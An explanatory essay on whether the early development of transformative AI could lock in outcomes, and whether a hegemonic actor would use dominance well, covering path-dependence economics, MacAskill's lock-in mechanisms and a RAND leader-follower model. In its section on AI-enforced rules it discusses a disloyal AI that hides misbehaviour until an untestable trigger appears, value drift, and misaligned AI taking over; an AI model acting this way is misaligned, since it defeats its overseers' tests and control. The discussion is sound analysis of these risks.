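# Path dependence in the development of transformative AI, and whether hegemonic actors produce good or bad outcomes

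## What do path dependence and hegemony mean in AI development?

Path dependence, a term from economic history, means that the later states of a process depend on the order and accidents of its earlier ones. Hegemony, a term from the study of international relations, means that one actor is so much stronger than all others that they cannot check it. Both ideas are used in the debate about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. If the first years of this technology shape a very long period of later history, then it matters how many actors control it in those years, who they are, and whether a dominant actor tends to use its position well or badly.

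### Path dependence

Most economists learned of path dependence through a story about typewriters. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) defined a path-dependent sequence as one in which remote events, some of them pure chance, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. His example was the keyboard. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had built a writing machine whose typebars jammed when struck in quick succession. He rearranged the keys by trial and error until the typebars jammed less often, and in the 1870s the arms maker Remington began selling a machine with nearly today's layout. At the start of the 1880s there were hardly more than 5,000 of these machines in the United States. Rival inventors had found mechanisms that did not need the layout, and some of them sold a more sensible keyboard. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was converging on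 QWERTY.

David's explanation begins with touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s and was taught from the start on Remington's keyboard. Offices wanted machines that trained typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that offices owned. Every new user made the system cheaper for the next one. A typist who had learned one layout could not easily learn another, but a manufacturer could rearrange the keys at little cost. Manufacturers therefore adapted their machines to the typists, and Remington's layout went from a small early lead to being the standard.

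David compared this process to an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The share of red balls fluctuates at first, then settles at a level determined by chance. *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* (Mailler, 2023) explains that after *n* draws the number of red balls is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to *n* + 1, so the share is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

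If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and red's long-run share *x* follows a Beta(2,1) distribution, with density 2*x*. That single draw raises red's expected long-run share from 1/2 to 2/3, and its chance of ending up in the majority from 1/2 to 3/4. A red draw later on has almost no effect. When the urn holds 50 red and 50 blue balls, it raises red's expected long-run share from 0.5 to 51/101, or about 0.505.

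The lesson changes with the rule for adding balls. If every draw adds fixed numbers of balls of both colours, the starting mix can stop mattering. Under one such rule that Mailler describes, the urn tends to a split of about 37 to 63 whether it began with one ball of each colour or with a million of one and one of the other. Stronger feedback than in the simple urn has the opposite effect. David cites a theorem by the economist W. Brian Arthur and colleagues that in urns with unbounded increasing returns, one colour's share goes to 100 per cent. Which of these urns AI development resembles depends largely on how fast followers catch up with a leader.

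Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, turned the idea into a model of markets. Two technologies compete, each improves as more people adopt it, and two kinds of buyer with opposite tastes arrive in random order. In Puffert's illustration of the model in *Path Dependence*, a buyer gets 10 from the technology he prefers and 8 from the other, plus 1 for every ten people who have already adopted the one he chooses. Once technology A leads by more than 20 adopters, even buyers who prefer B do better with A, and everybody buys A from then on. Arthur concluded that in such markets the winner may be the worse technology, small taxes or subsidies may fail to dislodge it, nobody can predict it from supply and demand alone, and small early events do not average out. For example, on an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers have no preference for left or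 right, a dog running into the road may settle which side everyone drives on.

### Does dependence on history make the result worse?

David went further and wrote that competition had led the typewriter industry to standardise on "the wrong system". The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this claim. In *Path Dependence* (1998), they separate three degrees of path dependence. In the first, a choice persists and does no harm, like the side on which a person parts his hair. In the second, it persists and turns out to be regrettable, though nobody could have known better at the time. In the third, it persists although a better, feasible alternative was available and people could have known it. They accept that the first two are common, but they count only the third, an avoidable error, as a market failure, and they found no convincing instance of it in private markets. They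 add that less is known about path dependence outside markets.

Liebowitz and Margolis are doubtful because somebody usually stands to profit from preventing the error. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A pays 10 at the start and gains 1 with every ten adopters, while technology B pays only 4 at the start but gains 3. Each newcomer picks A, although after 90 adoptions A pays 19 and B would have paid 31. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that the owner of B could sell below cost to the first customers and earn the money back later. That works if B has an owner who can foresee its later payoffs. Puffert points out that foresight is usually poor in the cases economists study. Foresight may not help either, since Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can make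 the problem worse.

The critics were partly right about the keyboard. David had relied on wartime US Navy experiments in which typists retrained on the rival Dvorak keyboard repaid the cost within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments were dubious and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at two to six per cent at most. Puffert reports a higher estimate, about 10 per cent, from the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, but agrees that switching would cost more than it would gain. Liebowitz and Margolis never rebutted David's account of how touch-typing lessons made QWERTY dominant. So an accident of the 1880s probably did determine the standard keyboard, which has lasted for well over a century, but the loss is modest.

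Britain's coal wagons are stronger evidence that path dependence can do real harm. They were tiny, badly braked and divided among many owners, and they survived until the middle of the twentieth century. By one historian's estimate, which Puffert reports, larger wagons under the railways' own control would have cut operating costs by about 56 per cent. But the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, and regulation protected the collieries that owned them. The change came only after the government nationalised both railways and mines. Advocates of concentrated control can cite this case, because a single owner made a change that many separate owners had failed to arrange. North America's railways are a counterexample. They had six track gauges in wide use by the 1870s, and a continental standard emerged quickly once long-distance traffic grew, partly through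 mergers into larger systems and partly through cooperation among companies that stayed independent.

Three claims tend to run together in arguments of this kind, and each needs its own evidence.

- **History matters.** Evidence for this is an early event that could easily have gone otherwise and would have led somewhere else. Rivals for the contract to build the Liverpool and Manchester Railway wanted a gauge of 5 feet 6 inches; had they won, much of the world's track might be wider today.
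- **The effects last.** This takes a mechanism that resists correction. Liebowitz and Margolis observe that an extinct turtle does not come back when shells become useful again, whereas people who gave up large car engines can return to them when petrol is cheap.
- **We can tell which path is better.** This takes knowledge of where the paths lead, and such knowledge is scarcest at the beginning, when a small push would do most.

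David later wrote in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure. With AI, too, whether an outcome persists is a separate question from whether it is harmful. Someone may believe that it matters which company first builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people), doubt that it will still matter in two hundred years, and have no idea which company to prefer. Whether AI could bring about lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, concerns only how long the effects last, so a locked-in outcome could be excellent.

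### Hegemons, singletons and levels of control

Carnegie Council's *Hegemon* defines a hegemon as a preponderant state that can dominate international political and economic relations. With AI, the candidates are more varied. *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) sketches futures in which American companies, the American government with a few allies, a group of Chinese organisations, or a consortium of governments and firms controls the technology. Any of these could in principle become a hegemon, and so could a world government. But the strongest actor is not a hegemon if its rivals can still retaliate, regulate it or catch up.

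The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the related term "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes it as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a sufficiently powerful superintelligence (AI far beyond the human level), or even a moral code that everyone adopted and enforced on everyone else. Under such a code, nobody would need to be stronger than anybody else, so a singleton need not involve hegemony in the ordinary sense. A hegemon may also fall short of being a singleton because it leaves other states to run their own affairs. Bostrom notes that a singleton may contain a great variety of independent agents, and that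 it may be good, bad or neutral.

Most real proposals and worries concern something milder than hegemony. Under concentrated control, one or very few actors decide how the strongest AI is built and used. Control can be more or less concentrated, and a hegemon is the extreme case. A single project is one organisation, usually under one or more governments, that replaces competing developers of frontier AI.

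It also matters who holds the concentrated power. A firm may be far ahead of every other firm in its country and still answer to a government with courts, police and an army. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, therefore rates a private company as the developer least likely to end up governing the world. A national project has no such authority above it, though other countries can threaten war or withhold the parts it needs for making chips. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would face fewer such threats. All of this assumes a large intelligence explosion, in which AI does the research that improves AI and each improvement speeds up the next. Without one, competitors might soon catch up with the first project to reach AGI.

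Control can be concentrated at one of these levels while rivalry continues at another. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the case in which the United States merges all Western frontier developers into one project. That project would have a monopoly within the West, but the United States and China would still be in a race (competition in which each developer gains from arriving first and so is tempted to cut safety). The race might grow fiercer if China merged its own developers in response. Teams within the Western project might also keep racing one another.

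Something similar is already true without any merger. In May 2025, according to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's performance in clusters of AI chips and China had about 15 per cent. Segal calls that world bipolar. But the American share comes mostly from competing companies. Private investment in AI there exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025. The government does not simply command these firms, as a public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons showed. In China, Segal writes, the Communist Party is in charge, even where the interests of firms and the state diverge. A country's share of the world's chips is therefore a poor measure of how many people inside it decide how the chips are used.

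At the end of 2026 frontier AI has leaders but no hegemon. The American lead over China amounts to months, and one American company's lead over another may last only weeks. Three American companies, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, released new flagship models within ten days of one another in November, by the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* said the frontier had "changed hands again". Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, though a recent change in the index's method accounts for part of the gap. The same article cites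 an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that a leading Chinese model is six to seven months behind a leading American one, and other estimates of up to nine. Rankings also change quickly; an earlier Kimi model fell from third in the world in July to ninth by September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Talk of China drawing level is still common, but Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argues that it owes more to anxiety than to evaluations, which have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year.

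### Good or bad at what, and compared with what?

Whether a hegemon would produce good or bad outcomes is several questions, which can have different answers. A dominant developer might, for example, slow down to test its systems properly and still keep most of the gains for itself. The first question is whether catastrophe, through AI that escapes control, misuse or war, becomes more or less likely when fewer actors build the strongest systems. The second is whether a hegemon would make better long-run decisions. Bostrom argues that a singleton could solve coordination problems, such as arms races, that may defeat a world of independent powers. He also argues that a bad singleton would have no neighbours to lose people to, copy or fall behind, as a badly run state does now. The third question is who gets the income from advanced AI and who may use it. Puffert's point about technical standards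 applies here, since two outcomes can be equally efficient overall but have different winners, which Liebowitz and Margolis's three degrees of path dependence don't account for.

Each question also needs a fair comparison. Liebowitz and Margolis used a standard from the economist Oliver Williamson, who asked critics of any arrangement to name a feasible alternative that would do better even after accounting for the difficulty of getting there. Comparing a wise world government with a reckless race, or well-regulated competition with a dictatorship, doesn't help anyone choose, because it sets a good version of one arrangement against a bad version of another. Forethought judges that the difference between good and bad versions of a single project, or of several, is much larger than the difference between one project and several. For safety, the realistic alternative to one developer is a handful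 of them under whatever rules governments manage to enforce, perhaps including a common rule that limits the pace of AI research for every developer while leaving them separate. For long-run decisions, it is the present mixture of democracies, autocracies and large companies, judged by their actual record. For benefits, it is a market in which a few firms compete to sell access to their models and many people can afford only some of what those firms sell.

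## Could the way advanced AI arrives fix its outcomes for a very long time?

Cities, firms and dynasties that led their rivals have usually lost the lead within a few centuries, and nobody at the time could have predicted what would replace them. Critics of very long-range planning generalise from such cases to the wash-out objection, which holds that the effects of present actions eventually wash out. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on improving the long-run future, MacAskill (2025) defines an action's effects as washing out by time *T* if the action makes no predictable difference, or only a negligible one, to the value of any time after *T*. If the effects of who first builds AGI wash out in two hundred years, the choice of developer still matters a great deal to people living in that period, but not to anyone later.

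The Latecomer's *Don’t make moral calculations based on the far future* argues that every action has so many possible consequences, good and bad, that no estimate about a billion years from now is ever justified. It says we can guess at the next hundred years and perhaps the next thousand, but the well-being of people in a billion years should count for nothing in today's decisions.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the case for longtermism explains that human survival and human extinction are both persistent states, which tend to last once they come about. So to many people who care about the far future, preventing extinction may look like the one reliable way to help distant generations.

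The philosopher MacAskill thinks human extinction would probably not leave this part of the cosmos empty. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation above 50 per cent. If none did, he gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle here. That leaves roughly a 25 per cent chance that no civilisation would replace ours. Preventing extinction therefore mostly affects which civilisation lives here, and its value depends on how ours compares with the possible replacements. The same applies to preventing an AI takeover, since AI that disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilisation. MacAskill sees no strong reason to accept these comparisons but rule out comparing a future under US hegemony with one under Chinese hegemony.

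This argument from consistency has force against someone who fears an AI takeover for its long-run effects but dismisses all other long-run effects. Someone who rejects every comparison of this kind can accept the argument without changing their views.

### Three conditions and a definition

The fourth essay in the series, Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), sets three conditions that an effect must meet to escape the objection. It must be path-dependent, meaning that it could easily not have happened, it must last, in expectation, for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it must change the expected value of the future in a way we can predict. People conflate the same three claims when they discuss typewriters and railways, but here the second claim covers a vastly longer period.

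MacAskill defines lock-in as a sharp narrowing of the likely long-run outcomes, a definition he takes from *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023). The paper's definition also requires notable uncertainty beforehand, and it applies to single features of the world, such as the values that powerful actors hold. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a state in which key features of civilisation are almost impossible to change. The problem with Ord's version is that it depends on who has the power to change what. If a dictator could free everyone but never will, change is still possible, so Ord's version wouldn't count the situation as lock-in.

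The newer definition also covers cases in which society keeps changing. For example, after a victory by the United States or China, the victor's system of government might change dramatically many times, yet which country won might still affect how well things go. Finnveden and colleagues admit that the definition has a weakness, because it treats a rash decision to freeze society the same as the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen to a new argument.

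MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly because of events other than extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance measures how widely the possible values spread around their average. The estimate is a personal judgement, and MacAskill gives no calculation for it. The first draw from David's urn has an effect of about the same size, cutting the variance of red's long-run share from 1/12 to 1/18, and it still leaves a great deal open. The estimate would also fit a century that has a one-in-three chance of deciding everything and otherwise decides nothing.

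### Rules that an AI enforces

Suppose a hegemon wants its constitution to last indefinitely. MacAskill describes four steps:

1. Train an AGI that understands the constitution and has its enforcement as a goal.
2. Let that AGI run the country, or build every military and police AI so that it obeys the constitution and stops anyone from building disloyal ones.
3. Store copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in many places.
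4. Reload the original from time to time, and have it check the working versions, which change as they learn.

He compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of leaving the Supreme Court to interpret it.

Finnveden and colleagues argue in detail that such an institution could work. It would have to preserve its founders' intentions, keep acting on them, and survive enemies and natural disasters.

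Preserving information is the easiest part. If each of three copies of a binary digit has an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies the figure is about 0.001 per cent, and it keeps falling exponentially as copies are added. Redundancy also works for computation, where the extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. An AGI could also store a mind that answers questions about new dilemmas, whereas readers of the Bible have only the text and cannot question the people who wrote it.

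Natural disasters are a small threat as well. A local one cannot destroy every copy, and Ord puts the risk of a natural catastrophe that would end or permanently cripple civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. An AI civilisation would face even less risk, because it could store enough energy to last years without sunlight and would not catch biological diseases.

Human opponents would have little chance against an institution that was already dominant and had AI workers for every essential task. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight A100 chips, which together probably perform at least as many operations per second as a human brain. A rich future society could therefore afford one AI guard for every person. Finnveden and colleagues doubt that the institution would need so many, because it might be enough to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a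 rival institution or leaving for unoccupied parts of space.

They are less confident that AI would faithfully carry out the rules. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an advanced AI the goals its developers intend, which is called the alignment problem. But they argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, for three reasons. Human-level AI would be enough. The AI could be slow and expensive, because a dominant institution could ban competing systems. And founders who want to prevent, say, the use of certain weapons can tolerate some mistakes about borderline cases.

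Even an AI that starts out loyal may drift. Copying protects its data against damage, but an AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning can change it even when it processes data correctly. The institution could reset its systems often, have less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones, and put hard questions to a fresh copy of the original. But the fresh copy would need a briefing on a world its makers never saw, and its answer might depend on the order in which it heard the arguments. The institution could brief many copies differently and compare their answers. If they disagreed, it could avoid the question or, in the extreme case, stop all philosophical inquiry and technological development. That would make stability easier to maintain, but it would also make life under the institution worse.

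Tests could also miss a disloyal AI that waits to misbehave until it sees a signal no tester can produce, such as the factors of a number too large for anyone to factorise yet. The proposed answer is to supervise the AI closely whenever it meets an unprecedented input and to read its intentions from its internal workings. This depends on great progress in interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute. A majority vote among copies of an AI helps only if their errors are independent, and identical copies share every flaw in their design, so adding more copies can't correct those flaws. Finnveden and colleagues name cyberattacks as their main uncertainty about outside threats, since a single hack might do worldwide damage where power is centralised.

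They add that if alignment fails, ordinary human politics probably won't return. Misaligned AI would more likely rule, and its goals might last just as long. This is a good reply if alignment fails early, but it is weaker against slow drift over many centuries, which would bring back the unpredictability that the wash-out objection relies on.

They conclude that long-term stability is feasible, but say much less about how likely it is. They think stability for millions of years on Earth is quite achievable, because it is compatible with complete stagnation. They also think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if no alien civilisation disrupted it.

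### Which mechanisms need a hegemon?

This kind of constitution doesn't require a hegemon. One country could enforce it within its own borders, and it would last as long as the country kept its share of world power. Two rival powers could even sign a treaty that AI enforces, provided each could verify that the other's military and police AI would obey the treaty. A hegemon could enforce a constitution worldwide without anyone else's consent.

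**Immortality** works at any scale. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s with an AGI that closely imitated his personality, and copies of it filling every post in the Politburo, police and army. How much ageing matters in practice is uncertain. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But they also cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, in which the average dictator would have stayed in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power in other ways, so immortality makes a big difference only once those dangers are gone.

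**Designed successors** would remove another source of change. Values now shift between generations because children do not inherit all their parents' values, but most future minds may be AIs, whose values their makers can choose. MacAskill therefore expects that the people of a future dictatorship would sincerely support it, and that the regime would not need to spy on them because they could never want to rebel. A democracy might also end moral progress by accident, if that progress depends on new generations thinking afresh and parents and companies build today's moral opinions into every new mind.

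**Self-modification** would let people make their own beliefs and preferences permanent. A believer might choose to be unable to doubt, and a party loyalist might choose to prefer the party forever. Social pressure could lead ordinary people to give themselves an unshakeable disgust for whatever their community condemns. Some changes would also guard against reversal, such as a desire to obey a certain teacher and to keep that desire. These changes would matter much in the long run only if the people who made them also kept power for a very long time.

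**The end of technological disruption** would remove a source of social change that affects everyone. Farming brought people together in large groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. A civilisation that had discovered nearly everything there is to discover would face no more shocks of this sort. Its leaders would also forecast better, and so avoid many of the mistakes that have led past leaders to lose power.

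**Global concentration of power** is the only mechanism that by definition involves a hegemon, or something close to one. It removes conquest, competition and the example of more successful neighbours as sources of change. A world dictator might still reflect carefully or give up power, but nobody could make him defend his opinions, and whoever wins such a position may be worse than the average person.

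**Lasting dominance of defence over attack** could freeze the division of territory even without a hegemon. Nuclear weapons favour the defender, because even a much stronger aggressor doesn't want to suffer a nuclear strike. On Earth, periods when defence had the advantage, such as those of castles and trench warfare, have been temporary. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems would be easier to defend than to attack, since an invader would have to cross many light-years in full view. Whoever was strongest or richest when settlement began might then keep most resources indefinitely. Settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion, because sending small probes to every reachable galaxy would take only as much energy as the Sun produces in minutes or hours. But he doesn't count frozen borders alone as lock-in, since ideas can still cross them.

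Competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least certain to remove. Karnofsky makes this point in *Weak point in “most important century”* about his earlier argument that ours may be the most important century in history. He sees three ways military competition might end, only the first of which produces a hegemon. One developer might turn a lead of a few months into the equivalent of centuries of progress, the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements might turn out to be nearly impossible to conquer.

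If competition continues, the future may still be predictable. Karnofsky imagines a galaxy that fills up with beings who do little except strive for resources, because beings with other interests lose. So a world of many independent powers may have as few possible outcomes as a world with one. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's essay, similarly objected that immortal rivals with conflicting values would keep evolving through natural selection. Finnveden and colleagues give a partial answer, which is that selection no longer favours some values over others if AI systems pursue money and power equally well whatever their ultimate goals. We don't know whether that condition holds, and a society that spends part of its wealth on art or leisure has less left for defence.

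### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime doesn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make a further 20 years very likely, then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine adds more than a year to life expectancy every year. The point of no return might then come well before anyone has the means to make a regime permanent.

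How well this works depends on the chance of failure at each step. The table shows the chance that such a regime survives if each term is twice as long as the one before. For comparison, the last row uses a constant risk per decade instead.

| Chance of losing power | After 5 terms (310 years) | After 10 terms (10,230 years) | Forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in every term | 59% | 35% | 0 |
| 10% in the first term, then half as much each time | 82% | 81% | 81% |
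| 50% in the first term, then half as much each time | 30% | 29% | 29% |
| 10% in every decade | 4% | practically 0 | 0 |

The general rule comes from survival analysis. Let *h*(*t*) be the risk of losing power per unit of time at time *t*, for a regime that has lasted until then. Its chance of lasting beyond *t* is

*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *h*(*s*) d*s*).

The regime has some chance of lasting forever only if its total risk over all future time is finite. A constant risk of 10 per cent per term narrowly fails this condition. Because the terms double in length, the yearly risk falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, but the total still grows without limit, though very slowly. Such a regime would have about a 6 per cent chance of lasting a billion years. Longer terms alone can therefore make a regime last a very long time, but to have a chance of lasting forever, it also needs each term to be safer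 than the last.

Companies don't seem to become less likely to fail as they age. *The mortality of companies*, a study of how long firms survive, reports earlier findings that an exponential curve fits the lifespans of Italian, Spanish and French firms well, which means that an old firm is about as likely to fail next year as a young one. Some researchers expect the risk to rise with age, because old firms accumulate rules and stale relationships, or because they adapt closely to conditions that later change. A hegemon at the end of technological progress would not face competitors or changing conditions, but it could still decay from within. Its rulers couldn't count on this risk falling over time, so they would need specific measures to lower it, such as the loyal AI described above.

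Leaders would have reasons to try to fix outcomes for a very long time. If AI speeds up research and politics, a person might live through centuries' worth of upheaval in a few years, and leaders who only wanted to stay safe for a normal lifetime would have to make society much more stable than it is now. Finnveden and colleagues point out that once leaders had done this, making the stability last longer might take little extra effort. Longer lives would give even selfish rulers a reason to plan further ahead. Rulers have also made many such attempts before. For example, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

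Karnofsky adds that a society must decline lock-in again and again to stay open, but may only need to choose it once for it to last. If an open society had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of falling into a permanent state, it would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so within a thousand years. The argument applies even without a hegemon or a villain, but it assumes that at least one permanent state is possible and that the yearly risk doesn't fall as people learn to guard against it.

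### Does the argument survive its critics?

The oldest reason to doubt that AI could fix outcomes for a very long time is that past regimes have not lasted. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century. MacAskill replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The comparison shows that unpredictable change can end, but a sceptic may fairly ask why it would end in this case. His answer is the list of mechanisms, each of which would remove something that has brought down governments or changed values in the past.

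The economist Robin Hanson is not persuaded. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of an earlier book by MacAskill, he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also last forever in principle, but in practice it rots. Hanson is right that immortality alone is not enough, but the later argument also relies on being able to restore founders from a backup to inspect their successors, which no city or nation has been able to do. Hanson also notes that any earthly power would probably meet alien competitors in about a billion years, so "forever" is inaccurate, though the difference hardly matters for a decision about AI in this decade.

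MacAskill's timing is also open to doubt. He expects most of the mechanisms within decades because he takes an intelligence explosion seriously, and in the Forethought summary he put the chance of one starting within ten years at more than one in three. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the usual case for an explosion assumes far too much growth. If machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it grows that much in just under eighteen months and becomes infinite a few days later. Thorstad also describes a well-known 1960 model in which world population became infinite in 2026, whereas the United Nations projection he cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

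Thorstad also argues that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. The productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, but chips kept improving at the same rate because companies devoted far more people and money to them. AI that does research could supply that extra effort itself, so falling productivity does not rule out an explosion, but research effort would have to grow faster than the difficulty of the problems.

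Slow progress would weaken the case for lock-in through a hegemon more than the case for lock-in within a single country. Finnveden and colleagues assume only human-level AI, so a government could still build AI-enforced institutions if progress were slow. But rivals would have more time to catch up with a leader, and new inventions would disrupt politics for longer. Hanson goes further and writes that, of the scenarios MacAskill offers, only a very sudden takeoff seems remotely capable of making one set of values dominant worldwide.

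The condition that effects must be predictable is the hardest to meet. The mechanisms are reasons an outcome could last, but most of them give no reason to expect a good outcome rather than a bad one. Immortality might entrench tyrants, or it might give leaders long enough to learn from their mistakes. MacAskill gives clearer reasons about dictatorship, which he expects to be worse than average because it suppresses open debate and prevents people with different moral views from striking bargains that give each side what it cares about most. But those reasons concern one extreme form of control, and they are of little help in predicting whether, for example, a democratic coalition with a large lead would do better or worse than five competing companies. Every society that thinks hard enough about ethics might also reach similar moral views, in which case early events would matter much less,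 except where the founders had banned that kind of thinking.

People who don't know which path is best can try to keep several open. MacAskill suggests preventing autocracy, delaying claims on resources in space and making new global institutions explicitly temporary. This takes less foresight than choosing an outcome, because it assumes only that later generations will know more than we do. But stopping others from locking in their values may require a lot of power. Hanson argues that a central body strong enough to restrain competition between nations while humanity reflects could cause lock-in, and sooner than competition would. MacAskill had already acknowledged a "lock-in paradox" in his book, in which we may have to fix some institutions in place to prevent something worse. An expiry date helps only if somebody other than the institution can enforce it. Otherwise, a world government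 with a ten-year mandate would be in the same position as the regime in MacAskill's example at the start of its first term.

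## When does an early lead in AI become lasting dominance?

To lock in outcomes for a very long time, an actor has to get so far ahead that nobody can stop it. Technological leaders have usually found this hard, because copying an invention is easier than making it. Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for long periods by adopting existing technologies. On one view, rivals will catch up in AI the same way, by investing and imitating, and the only real uncertainty is how long they will take. On the opposing view, a lead in AI compounds, through an intelligence explosion or income that pays for more chips, so the leader may pull further ahead every year.

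The two standard terms for a winning lead describe different things. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced "decisive strategic advantage", which an actor has when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, introduced "decisive economic advantage", a lead that widens through economic feedback until the follower can no longer contest it. Bostrom's term concerns what an actor could do with its lead, including by force, while Sytsma's concerns whether the gap is growing, which can begin while the gap is still small. A country could therefore have a decisive economic advantage and still not dare to invade a nuclear-armed neighbour.

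### A model of a leader and a follower

Sytsma models two blocs of countries in a world where AGI can do any job that a person can. The model tracks four gaps between them:

- *T*, technology: how good each bloc's AI is
- *D*, deployment: how widely its economy uses AI
- *H*, hardware: the chips, data centres and electricity that run the AI
- *K*, capital: other productive assets, such as factories

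Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of zero means the two are equal, and a gap of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much.

Better AI is worth using more widely, so a technology gap widens the deployment gap. Wide use produces data and experience that improve the AI, so a deployment gap widens the technology gap. Both raise income, and income pays for hardware. Imitation, saturated markets and the follower's own building programmes pull the other way. Once the leader's initial head start is over, the equations are

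d*T*/d*t* = *aT* + *βE*

d*D*/d*t* = *bD* + *ρT* − *τ* max(*D* − *H*, 0)

d*H*/d*t* = *cH* + *μY*

*Y* = 0.3*K* + 0.7(*T* + *E*).

*Y* is the income gap. *E* is the deployment gap that the hardware can support, which is the smaller of *D* and *H*. *a*, *b* and *c* give each gap's effect on its own growth, and a negative value makes the gap shrink. Sytsma always makes *b* and *c* negative but lets *a* be positive, which represents an intelligence explosion in the model. *β* is how much AI improves through use, *ρ* is how strongly better AI encourages wider use, *τ* is how strongly a hardware shortage holds deployment back, and *μ* is how much extra income goes into hardware.

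A lead can widen even when *a* is negative. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps grow whenever *βρ* > *ab*, that is, whenever the product of the two cross-feedbacks exceeds the product of the two decay rates. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. In one example, *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9 and *a* and *b* are both −0.2, so *βρ* is 0.81 and *ab* is 0.04. Equal gaps in technology and deployment then lose 20 per cent a year to imitation and saturation but gain 90 per cent from each other, so they grow at a net rate of 70 per cent a year and double in about a year. Because the gaps are logarithms, doubling a gap squares the underlying ratio. A 10 per cent lead would become a lead of nearly 50 per cent after two years, and the leader would be more than twenty times ahead after five. In another example, AI progress stalls. *β* is 0.05, *ρ* is 0.1 and both decay rates are −0.25, so *βρ* is only 0.005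 while *ab* is 0.0625, and the lead fades.

A leader with a flywheel this strong would soon run short of chips. If capital adjusts quickly, the lead then widens when *βμ* > *a*(*c* + *μ*). With the flywheel example's other values (*μ* = 0.1 and *c* = −0.2), the left side is 0.09 and the right side is 0.02, so the gap still widens, but it takes about four and a half years to double. A hardware shortage therefore slows the leader down but doesn't necessarily help the follower, because the leader can afford to build more data centres. In a milder example of Sytsma's, though, the gap would widen if hardware were plentiful but shrinks when hardware is scarce.

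Slow investment in other capital matters less because it delays the growth of the income gap but, when hardware is plentiful, cannot stop a feedback loop that has already started.

### Results of 4,000 simulations

Nobody has measured *β* or *ρ*, and several other values are guesses too, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and capital adjusted either quickly or slowly.

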